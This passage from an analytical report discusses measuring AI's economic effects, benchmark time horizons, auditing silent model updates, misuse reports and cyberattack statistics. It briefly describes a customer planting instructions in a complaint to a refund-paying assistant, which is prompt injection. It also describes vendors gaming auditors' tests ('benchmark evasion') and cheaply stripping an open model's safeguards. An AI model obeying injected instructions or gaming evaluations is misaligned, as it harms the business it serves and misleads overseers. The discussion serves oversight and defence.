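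Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a gain ten times as large. The table also includes three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. The two middle columns combine the inputs that the MIT Stone Center lists.

| Estimate | Affected share of output | Average cost saving | Gain in TFP | Points a year |
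|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% over 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% over 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 18% | 0.7% over 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 27% | 3.1% over 6 years | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 48% | 13.4% over 6 years | 2.10 |

(In the last three rows, the product of the two middle columns is slightly above the published gain, because the published gains come from a fuller model.)

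Most of the tenfold gap between the two 2024 estimates comes from the share of output affected, and much less comes from the size of the saving. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI could help with three times as much work as Acemoglu does, and that firms would find it profitable for about twice the share of that work. Task-exposure studies disagree most about how much work AI could help with. Acemoglu's inputs date from 2024, and both the range of tasks and the savings have probably grown since.

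Usage records suggest a larger effect. McCrory estimates from the tasks people bring to Claude that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade. This is far above most of the estimates in the table, although labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because firms also add capital. The estimate depends on how much time AI saves on each task and on whether people turn that time into output. The Danish records and METR's trial give reasons to doubt both the time savings and the extra output.

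Estimates for 2025 alone are also far apart. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution to TFP growth at about 0.01 percentage points. A survey of nearly 750 executives by Baslandze and colleagues implied labour productivity gains of about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. An effect of half a percentage point would be about a fifth of that year's growth, but still smaller than the revision to a single quarter's growth rate, so economists can cite the same national figures in support of either estimate.

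### What productivity figures show about capability

Productivity statistics can stay flat even when AI is very capable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect economic growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years and consider 10% extremely unlikely. A model can solve problems that no human expert could solve without changing how long it takes to build a house or care for a patient. Some capabilities would also never count as output. For example, a model that could break into banks' computers might cause great harm, but stealing money doesn't add to GDP.

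The series can still set an upper limit on AI's economic effect. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds about 2.1 points a year to TFP growth, and GDP growth reaches 15% by 2030. American labour productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI were already adding that much, everything else, including all the new data centres, would have added nothing, which is hard to believe. An effect of 0.07 points, or even 0.5, fits the figures easily. The limit applies only to what businesses have gained from AI so far, so it can't be used to distinguish a weak model from a strong one that few firms use well.

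Rising productivity is also a poor measure of AI capability. Productivity can jump because companies install more equipment, customers return after a slow year, or firms stop hiring while sales keep growing. The last of these could affect the next few readings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that payrolls were essentially unchanged in November, with a loss of 6,000 jobs. If hours stay flat too, almost any growth in output will count as productivity growth, whether or not AI contributed to it.

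Economists would have a stronger case for an AI effect if productivity rose most in the industries and firms that use AI most intensively, if it started to rise after they adopted AI, and if total factor productivity rose along with output per hour. Embedded AI makes this hard to test because firms that don't realise their software contains AI would be counted as non-users. If the AI helped them too, the measured difference between users and non-users would be too small.

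## Does testing a model show what a software feature built on it can do?

Evaluators can use tests to tell a weak model from a strong one, which they can't do with productivity statistics, but the results don't show what a software feature built on the model can do. The results apply to a specific model with the tools and instructions the evaluators chose. The software maker chooses different tools and instructions for its product and can later replace the model.

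### One model, two products

Evaluators usually want to know the most that a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check that it had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

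Software makers also have to consider cost, speed and safety. They add their own instructions to the user's request, decide which data the model can read and which files it can change, filter some requests and answers, and limit how long the model can work.

Suppose the furniture wholesaler uses two products that run on the same model. In an evaluator's test, the model had an hour and could write and run its own programs, so it checked 200 complaints against a separate file of orders and found the duplicates. The assistant in the wholesaler's spreadsheet program can't do that, because it can read only the open workbook and has to answer within 30 seconds. But the wholesaler's customer-service program lets the model look up orders, read the courier's records and pay refunds, so it can settle a complaint from start to finish. The model couldn't do this in the test, because the evaluator gave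 it no access to customers or money.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5 in four scaffolds on 50 spreadsheet tasks. The model got a similar share of cells right in each, but completed far fewer whole tasks in the three general programming scaffolds than in the one adapted to spreadsheets. The researchers also tested four products by hand, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 tasks. The products did no better than models in the researchers' own scaffold.

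*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave financial-modelling tasks to more than 18 AI agents, some of which shared a model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 ran in Claude Cowork, Claude Code and the researchers' own scaffold. The best agents in the developers' own products scored clearly higher than any in the researchers' scaffold, although the Excel add-ins scored lower than Claude's web version.

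The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Most tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* have one correct value for each cell, while Yen and colleagues also gave credit for readable formulas and layout, which developers may have worked on in their products. An evaluator who tested only the researchers' scaffolds would have underestimated the products in one study and might have overestimated them in the other.

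### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6:

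10 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1 hour

Someone who relies on an office feature every day should probably care more about the one hour than the ten.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace equal to tenfold growth in a year. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

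Measurement is getting harder because METR needs longer and longer tasks to challenge the best models. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing a long task also requires a person to do it, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that set. Researchers estimated the rest, and about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

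A few tasks can change a result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of almost 12 hours, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. A handful of optimisation tasks caused most of the difference, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same amount of progress each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going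 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has also added tasks that need judgement and that people have to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but measuring it takes more staff time and leaves more room for dispute.

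Ordinary work is less tidy than most test tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a different index, and some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible.

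These results don't show which model runs when someone presses a button in Excel. METR tests models by name, and it doesn't test all of them. In August 2026, its page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When Microsoft switched models in Excel that summer, the time horizons of the best public models stayed the same. A new record time horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that spreadsheet users have a better assistant.

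### How well office assistants do

The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* come closer to what office workers want from AI. Financial experts made 321 of them from company accounts and other business data. An agent has to complete a workbook, find and fix errors in one, or draw charts. An AI grader scores the charts against a checklist. Any other task counts as correct only if every cell matches the experts' version.

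| Model | Cells that needed changing and came out right | Tasks fully correct | Error-finding tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 35% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 27% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 17% | 7% |

The strict score suits a balance sheet, where one wrong cell can make the total wrong. It suits a list of complaints less well, because an assistant that sorts 190 of 200 correctly still saves the clerk a lot of work.

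These scores are from June 2026, and stronger models have since come out. Yen and colleagues tested some of them, and agents using Fable 5 did best, followed closely by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these agents often missed basic professional standards, and scores fell sharply on harder tasks. The study's AI grader agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgements. It also caught faults that comparing values would miss. In one workbook, for example, Claude's web version had pasted in correct numbers instead of formulas, so the results wouldn't update if someone changed an input.

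Most people also give an assistant less guidance than these tests do. Instructions in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average 429 words, whereas the wholesaler's clerk typed one sentence. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a way to test ordinary requests. The researchers remove something, such as a chart, from a real user's workbook, then generate requests for the missing part at three levels of detail. Their 150 tasks could show whether an assistant succeeds only when the user explains everything, which a single average score would not show.

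Browser assistants are harder to test repeatedly, because the websites they visit change too. If an assistant can book a courier in June but not in July, the courier may have redesigned its booking page.

### How to detect a silent update

The most direct way to detect a silent update is to run the same tasks through the product every month. Researchers began doing this with chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Chen and others that tracked ChatGPT's capabilities and found that its behaviour drifted.

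A model's behaviour can change without its capability changing. Suppose a grading program runs each answer as code, and an updated model starts adding a sentence of explanation above the code. Every answer would fail, even though the code was as good as before.

The tester also needs enough tasks. Suppose a feature succeeds on 60% of tasks and an update raises this to 70%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of tasks in each round:

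(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Each round therefore needs about 350 tasks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compared products on 30 tasks. With that many, the tester could reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reached about 90%.

The formula assumes that each round uses different tasks. Reusing the same tasks reduces the number needed, because the tester can focus on those whose result changed. If the update fixes 15% of the tasks and breaks 5%, the net gain is still 10 points, but about 150 tasks are enough to detect it.

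Partial updates, such as Microsoft's in Excel, are much harder to detect. If only a fifth of a tester's requests reach a new model whose success rate is 10 percentage points higher, overall success rises from 60% to 62%. Detecting that rise with different tasks in each round would take about 9,300 tasks per round.

Comparing the wording of answers can reveal a change that success rates miss. In one test that Cai and colleagues examined, an auditor sends the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers:

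Difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between the sets

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. The difference should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.

When Cai and colleagues replaced smaller models with compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, this test detected the change less than 20% of the time. Programs that try to identify a model by its writing style did no better than guessing. But in earlier work, such programs distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy, so they should be more useful when a software maker switches from one developer's model to another's.

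*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive method. The auditor ranks the service's answer among several from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. The method also works better than earlier tests when a provider mixes the genuine model's answers with those of a substitute.

Both methods require a trusted copy of the model, which an auditor can have for an open-weight model but not for a closed model inside Excel. The auditor could instead compare the product's answers with its answers from last month. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause could be a new model, new instructions or a different randomness setting.

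Asking the assistant which model it is doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues instructed models from three companies to call themselves Llama, the name of Meta's model, the models' answers about their identity became much less accurate. Even without that instruction, the models usually gave only a model family and a developer.

Checking version labels, such as the model names in Microsoft's audit log, takes far less work than running any of these tests. An administrator can check whether test results changed on the date a new name appeared, but can't use the model's label to detect a change to its instructions or permissions. If software makers published a log of those changes too, testers could run a full round after each announced change and smaller checks in between.

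### Is it practical to test products?

The time and labor required are a serious objection to testing products. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test one model, and a software maker may use that model in dozens of features, with different settings for different customers. Experts spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks for *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Many products have no API, so someone has to click through every task or write a program that does it. The software maker may forbid such programs in its terms, and it can suspend the accounts of people who use them.

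But testers don't have to cover every product. A research group could choose the 20 most widely used AI features and run 150 repeated tasks through each every month. At three minutes per run, those 3,000 runs would take 150 hours, or about one full-time job. Automation would reduce the work, and Yen and colleagues have published code that operates products through their ordinary interfaces. Writing the tasks would take more work than running them, but testers could reuse most of them.

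If testers reuse tasks, a software maker could recognise them and send them to a better model than its customers get, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Testers can make this harder by keeping the tasks private, replacing some each month and using ordinary paid accounts.

Legal protection is better than special access, because a software maker that gives researchers their own accounts knows whose requests to treat well. A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, would let researchers use the version that customers have. In return, researchers could agree to use invented data, keep to normal volumes and report security faults privately before publishing. A software maker could reasonably object to a tester who overloads its service, but has much less reason to object to 150 spreadsheet tasks a month on a paid account.

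A sample of the most popular products would miss specialised ones, such as a program for pharmacists, where a bad update could do more harm to each person it affects. Adding a few randomly chosen smaller products each month would catch some of these cases, and the makers of smaller products would know that theirs could be chosen.

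## Can records of ordinary use reveal the spread of dangerous capabilities?

Records of ordinary use can show that a capable model has reached more people, but reveal very little about whether anyone misuses it. Surveys, usage records and workplace counts describe what most people do with AI. People who use it for cyberattacks or weapons development are rare and hide what they are doing. Developers' misuse reports and official counts of attacks are better evidence of misuse, though they seldom show which product an attacker used.

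### What developers check before release

Before releasing a model, leading developers test it for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm. They can test its ability to carry out cyberattacks by putting it in a practice network and counting the weaknesses it finds and exploits. They can test whether it helps with biological weapons by having experts grade its answers. They can also give novices a harmless laboratory task and compare the results of those who have the model with those who have only a search engine. The difference is called uplift. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also uses the term in real cases to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it.

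A worrying result can delay or restrict a release. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release in spring 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. It also describes an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release.

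These checks don't establish who will get the model later, through which products, or with which safeguards. By 23 July, Microsoft was using customer feedback to compare its own Excel model with GPT-5.6, so some version of GPT-5.6 had probably reached spreadsheet users within about a month of the restricted launch.

Safeguards can also change after release, because many are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. People who use Claude directly can read such a notice, but those who use it through a spreadsheet will see it only if the software maker passes it on.

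### The argument for worrying about embedded AI

The worry that ordinary software could spread dangerous capabilities unnoticed has four parts:

1. Dangerous abilities grow out of general ones, so a model that gets better at programming also gets better at attacking computers.
2. Software makers put such models behind ordinary features, which widens access without any user or employer deciding to have it.
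3. Nobody counts the people who gain access this way.
4. Therefore the risk of severe harm can grow without anyone noticing.

The link between general and dangerous abilities is well supported for cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. As evidence, he says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

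Spreadsheet software can contain this kind of ability too. The model that Microsoft put into Excel in July was originally a programming model, so it may well have more hacking ability than any spreadsheet task requires. In biology, a model's abilities are less directly tied to dangerous capability, because explaining a laboratory method doesn't supply the materials, equipment or practical skill.

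Embedded features widen access mostly for people who could already open a free chatbot. Many features limit what a user can ask. Autocomplete takes no requests, and an automatic meeting summary works only from the meeting. A spreadsheet assistant is closer to a chatbot because it accepts any text, but the software maker can filter requests and restrict the model's tools. These limits, along with an employer's log that ties each request to a named employee, give someone planning an attack good reasons to use something else.

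In two accounts of recent attacks, the attackers used AI from sources other than office assistants. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source security-testing tool with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

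Logging is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. If an attacker steals a firm's API key, the requests will appear to come from the firm. An attacker can also target an embedded assistant rather than use it as a tool. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's customer-service program lets a model read complaints and pay refunds. A dishonest customer could put instructions to the model in a complaint. The customer wouldn't need access to the assistant, and the possible damage would depend mostly on what the wholesaler allows the assistant to do. Embedding AI in more programs gives outsiders more assistants to attack this way, and I expect that to matter more than any extra access for employees.

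Developers count accounts and API traffic, and software makers count active users, but outsiders can't combine these figures to get the number of people using AI. Even a correct total would mostly consist of people using it for tasks such as sorting complaints and shortening emails.

Whether risk can grow unnoticed depends on the kind of harm. Common cyberattacks have victims, who eventually report them, but an attempt to build a biological weapon might produce no victims until it succeeded. A government relying on reports of harm could therefore receive its first one only after an attack.

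### Why samples of users miss rare misuse

Suppose one user in a million misuses an AI tool. The chance that a random sample of 20,000 users includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

If one user in a million used AI to commit a crime, researchers would need a sample of about 3 million users for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Misuse this rare would still be serious, because a billion users would include about 1,000 such people. Even if a survey's sample included one, that person probably wouldn't mention the crime.

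AI developers have enough data to include rare misuse but still have to find it. Google's study of how people use Gemini covered 14.7 million interactions. If one in a million was misuse, the data would contain about 15 cases. Suppose a program caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests:

Harmless requests flagged: 14,700,000 × 0.001 ≈ 14,700

Share of flagged requests that are misuse: 15 / (15 + 14,700) ≈ 0.1%

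Staff would have to check about a thousand flagged requests to find each real case. A developer's safety team can narrow the search by looking at all of an account's activity, but the privacy steps in studies of ordinary use prevent this. Google's ten-user minimum would also exclude a method of attack that only three people had tried.

Growth in ordinary use isn't a good proxy for growth in misuse. Doubling the number of users would double misuse only if the new users were as likely to misuse AI as the existing ones. People who get an assistant through a software update are probably less likely to misuse it than people who went looking for a capable model. Harm also depends on what a few attackers manage to do, which has little to do with the number of users.

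### What developers' misuse reports count

Anthropic's report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The cases come from investigators who could read the requests, so they are better evidence of how people misuse AI than a survey would be.

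The misuse cases that Anthropic publishes are poor evidence of how often people misuse AI. The company says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it has found. If its next report described twice as many cyberattacks, the cause could be more attacks, better detection or a different choice of examples. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, has the same limitation. It describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a fake think tank to spread political messages.

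Only one of Anthropic's cases, a distillation case, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos class of models, its most capable. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but the models were also available for less of the period and to fewer people at first, and skilled attackers may have avoided detection. Telling these explanations apart would require at least the number of users of each model and how long each was available.

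Counts of banned accounts avoid the problem of selected examples but mix trivial and serious violations. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to a later version of the same page. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), which cites the company's July update.

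That is more than 16 times as many as a year earlier, but misuse may have grown much less. Claude may have gained users, Anthropic may have become stricter, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts. Some bans were also mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 of the latest bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11%, compared with 4% in late 2024. The total also can't be used to work out how many banned users reached Claude through another company's software.

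Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, cover more than one developer's customers. But they rely heavily on news reports, so they overrepresent places with an active press and incidents that interest journalists. They also miss attacks whose victims never learned that AI was involved. These databases are useful for finding kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for, but a rise in entries may only reflect more news coverage of AI.

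### What attack statistics show

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software that security testers designed to check their own systems and that attackers have adopted. According to Martin, the agency found that this software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers, learns from its failures and costs little to run. The agency also found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

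The NCSC could recognise these attacks partly because the software makes many attempts and is easy to detect. It warned that future tools might be harder to detect. If so, investigators could attribute fewer attacks to AI while the real number rises.

Official warnings can also come late. On 3 November, British officials noted the surge in newly discovered software flaws but said experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may refer to slightly different things, but a firm that waited for the official report before improving its security would have lost more than two months.

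Japan has more detailed figures. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), from the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives monthly counts of data breaches caused by unauthorised access. The table uses these counts.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports with an unknown number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
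| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the total since April had already reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year.

The commission's figures don't show which breaches involved AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of them are thought to have done so. The figures also count reports rather than attacks, and the commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. They leave out financial and telecommunications firms that report to other ministries.

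Double counting could be a large problem. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a Japanese service for distributing information to customers, caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, the attack would add more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. The MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted only 237 breaches in November, so it can't have counted each affected company separately.

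Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) also gives a much lower count than the commission's. It reports 193 incidents for October, less than a quarter of the official number for half the month, but that was a 138% increase from September. Both counts rose steeply, so the increase is probably real, although neither shows how much of it AI caused.

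The commission could learn more by comparing reports of hacking with reports of breaches that AI doesn't make easier, such as lost laptops and letters sent to the wrong address. If both rose equally quickly, companies were probably becoming more willing to report. If only hacking reports rose, investigators could check a random sample of cases for signs of AI tools, and the commission could then estimate AI's share instead of guessing it from the timing.

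### Unknown models inside familiar products

To trace a risky model through the economy, a government would also have to know which products contain it. The House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and concluded that it was already widespread but that much of it was hard to track. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

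IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main examples of American companies using Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one also summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it.

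Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees' Republican chairs chose them while arguing for American alternatives. National figures on open-weight models seem to conflict. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which under 6% of consumers who use AI used open models, and data from the payments company Ramp showing that under 6% of businesses use the platforms associated with open models. But open models have recently gained a lot of market share on OpenRouter and Vercel, services that developers use to send requests to many models.

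These figures count different things, so all of them could be right, and none would necessarily include Airbnb's assistant. A guest who uses it probably doesn't know which model is answering, so a poll would miss it. Airbnb paid the Chinese developers nothing, so payment data could miss it too. If Airbnb sends requests straight to servers it controls, OpenRouter and Vercel have no record of them. The low figures are therefore reasonable estimates of how many people and firms knowingly choose open models, but weak evidence of how many use one inside another product.

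Most of this use isn't dangerous in itself. A model that summarises complaints about holiday flats doesn't become more dangerous because it came from China. But if someone finds a serious flaw in the model, nobody could produce a full list of the products that need fixing. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no usage record with a developer or a software maker.

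### Many products, few models

The KARTE attack shows how one supplier's failure can affect thousands of firms that seem unconnected. Software makers can similarly depend on the same AI model. Suppose ten office programs each have 10% of users, and seven of them use one developer's model. A fault in that model could affect 70% of users.

The damage depends on how quickly each software maker can switch models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Counting the products that use a model therefore overstates dependence on it when a substitute is ready, and understates it when one essential system has none.

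An unplanned test of such dependence took place in June 2026. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped access after the Trump administration declared its most advanced models a security risk and barred all users outside the United States. The government's action covered two models and, according to the Miami Herald (2026), lasted 19 days.

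The usual surveys are poorly suited to measuring the withdrawal's effects. A firm that switched to a different model for 19 days would have told the Census Bureau that it used AI before, during and after the switch. Anthropic's records can show how many requests disappeared, but not whether users moved to another company's model, did the work themselves or left it undone.

Software makers' records would be more useful. Suppose that in features built on the withdrawn models, users kept 60% of suggestions before the withdrawal and 54% during it. In similar features built on other models, the share fell from 60% to 59% over the same weeks:

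Effect of the withdrawal: (60 − 54) − (60 − 59) = 5 percentage points

A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that software makers had good substitutes ready or that few of them had built anything on the two models yet. A researcher could tell these apart by checking how many features used the models the day before access stopped.

### Does danger wait for wide use?

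In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly and that its largest effects will take decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes could do serious harm. They think safety work should concentrate on where people deploy AI. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would rely mainly on email filters and other defences outside the model.

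Good evidence supports much of this. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The NCSC's account of recent attacks also fits the view well, since following ordinary security advice would have stopped nearly all of them, whatever model the attackers used.

Those who think danger can come before wide use reply that an attack needs only a few capable people. Their best evidence is how quickly advanced cyber abilities became available to anyone. The House committees cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, the model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

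The attack figures also moved much faster than the adoption figures. Japanese breach reports rose fivefold between September and early October, while the share of US firms using AI barely moved in early October. These are different countries, and AI's part in the Japanese increase is uncertain. But if AI did cause much of it, people watching the adoption rate would have had no warning.

The disagreement is about whether the things that slow ordinary diffusion also slow attackers. Procurement, liability and staff training delay a hospital's adoption of AI, but not a criminal who has downloaded a model. They may even help the criminal by slowing the hospital's defences. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. In early December the agency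 went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about where to put defences seems right for the cyberattacks seen so far. A hospital doesn't need AI to close a former employee's account. Slow adoption is much less reassuring, because it is more typical of hospitals and wholesalers than of the people attacking them. It is least reassuring for biological weapons, because no software update can protect the victims and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Protection against those weapons has to come mostly from tests before release and limits on access, since the first clear sign in any record of use or harm might be the attack itself.

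## What could governments require software makers to report?

Governments could require software makers to report which model runs behind each widely used feature, how many people it reaches, when it changes, what it may do and what has gone wrong. At present a company that only adds someone else's model to its office software has to report almost none of this. American state laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful models. EU rules for ordinary software makers mainly cover what they have to tell their users.

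### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first of three similar state laws. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen defines a frontier model under the law as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, puts the revenue threshold for "large" developers, who have the heaviest duties, at $500 million a year.

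New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois also gives them 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. That requirement starts in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

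A software maker that sends requests to another company's model hasn't trained a frontier model, so none of these laws requires a report from it. In Illinois, the model's developer must report the model's release date, languages, types of input and output, intended uses and general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but it could do so without naming any product that contains the model.

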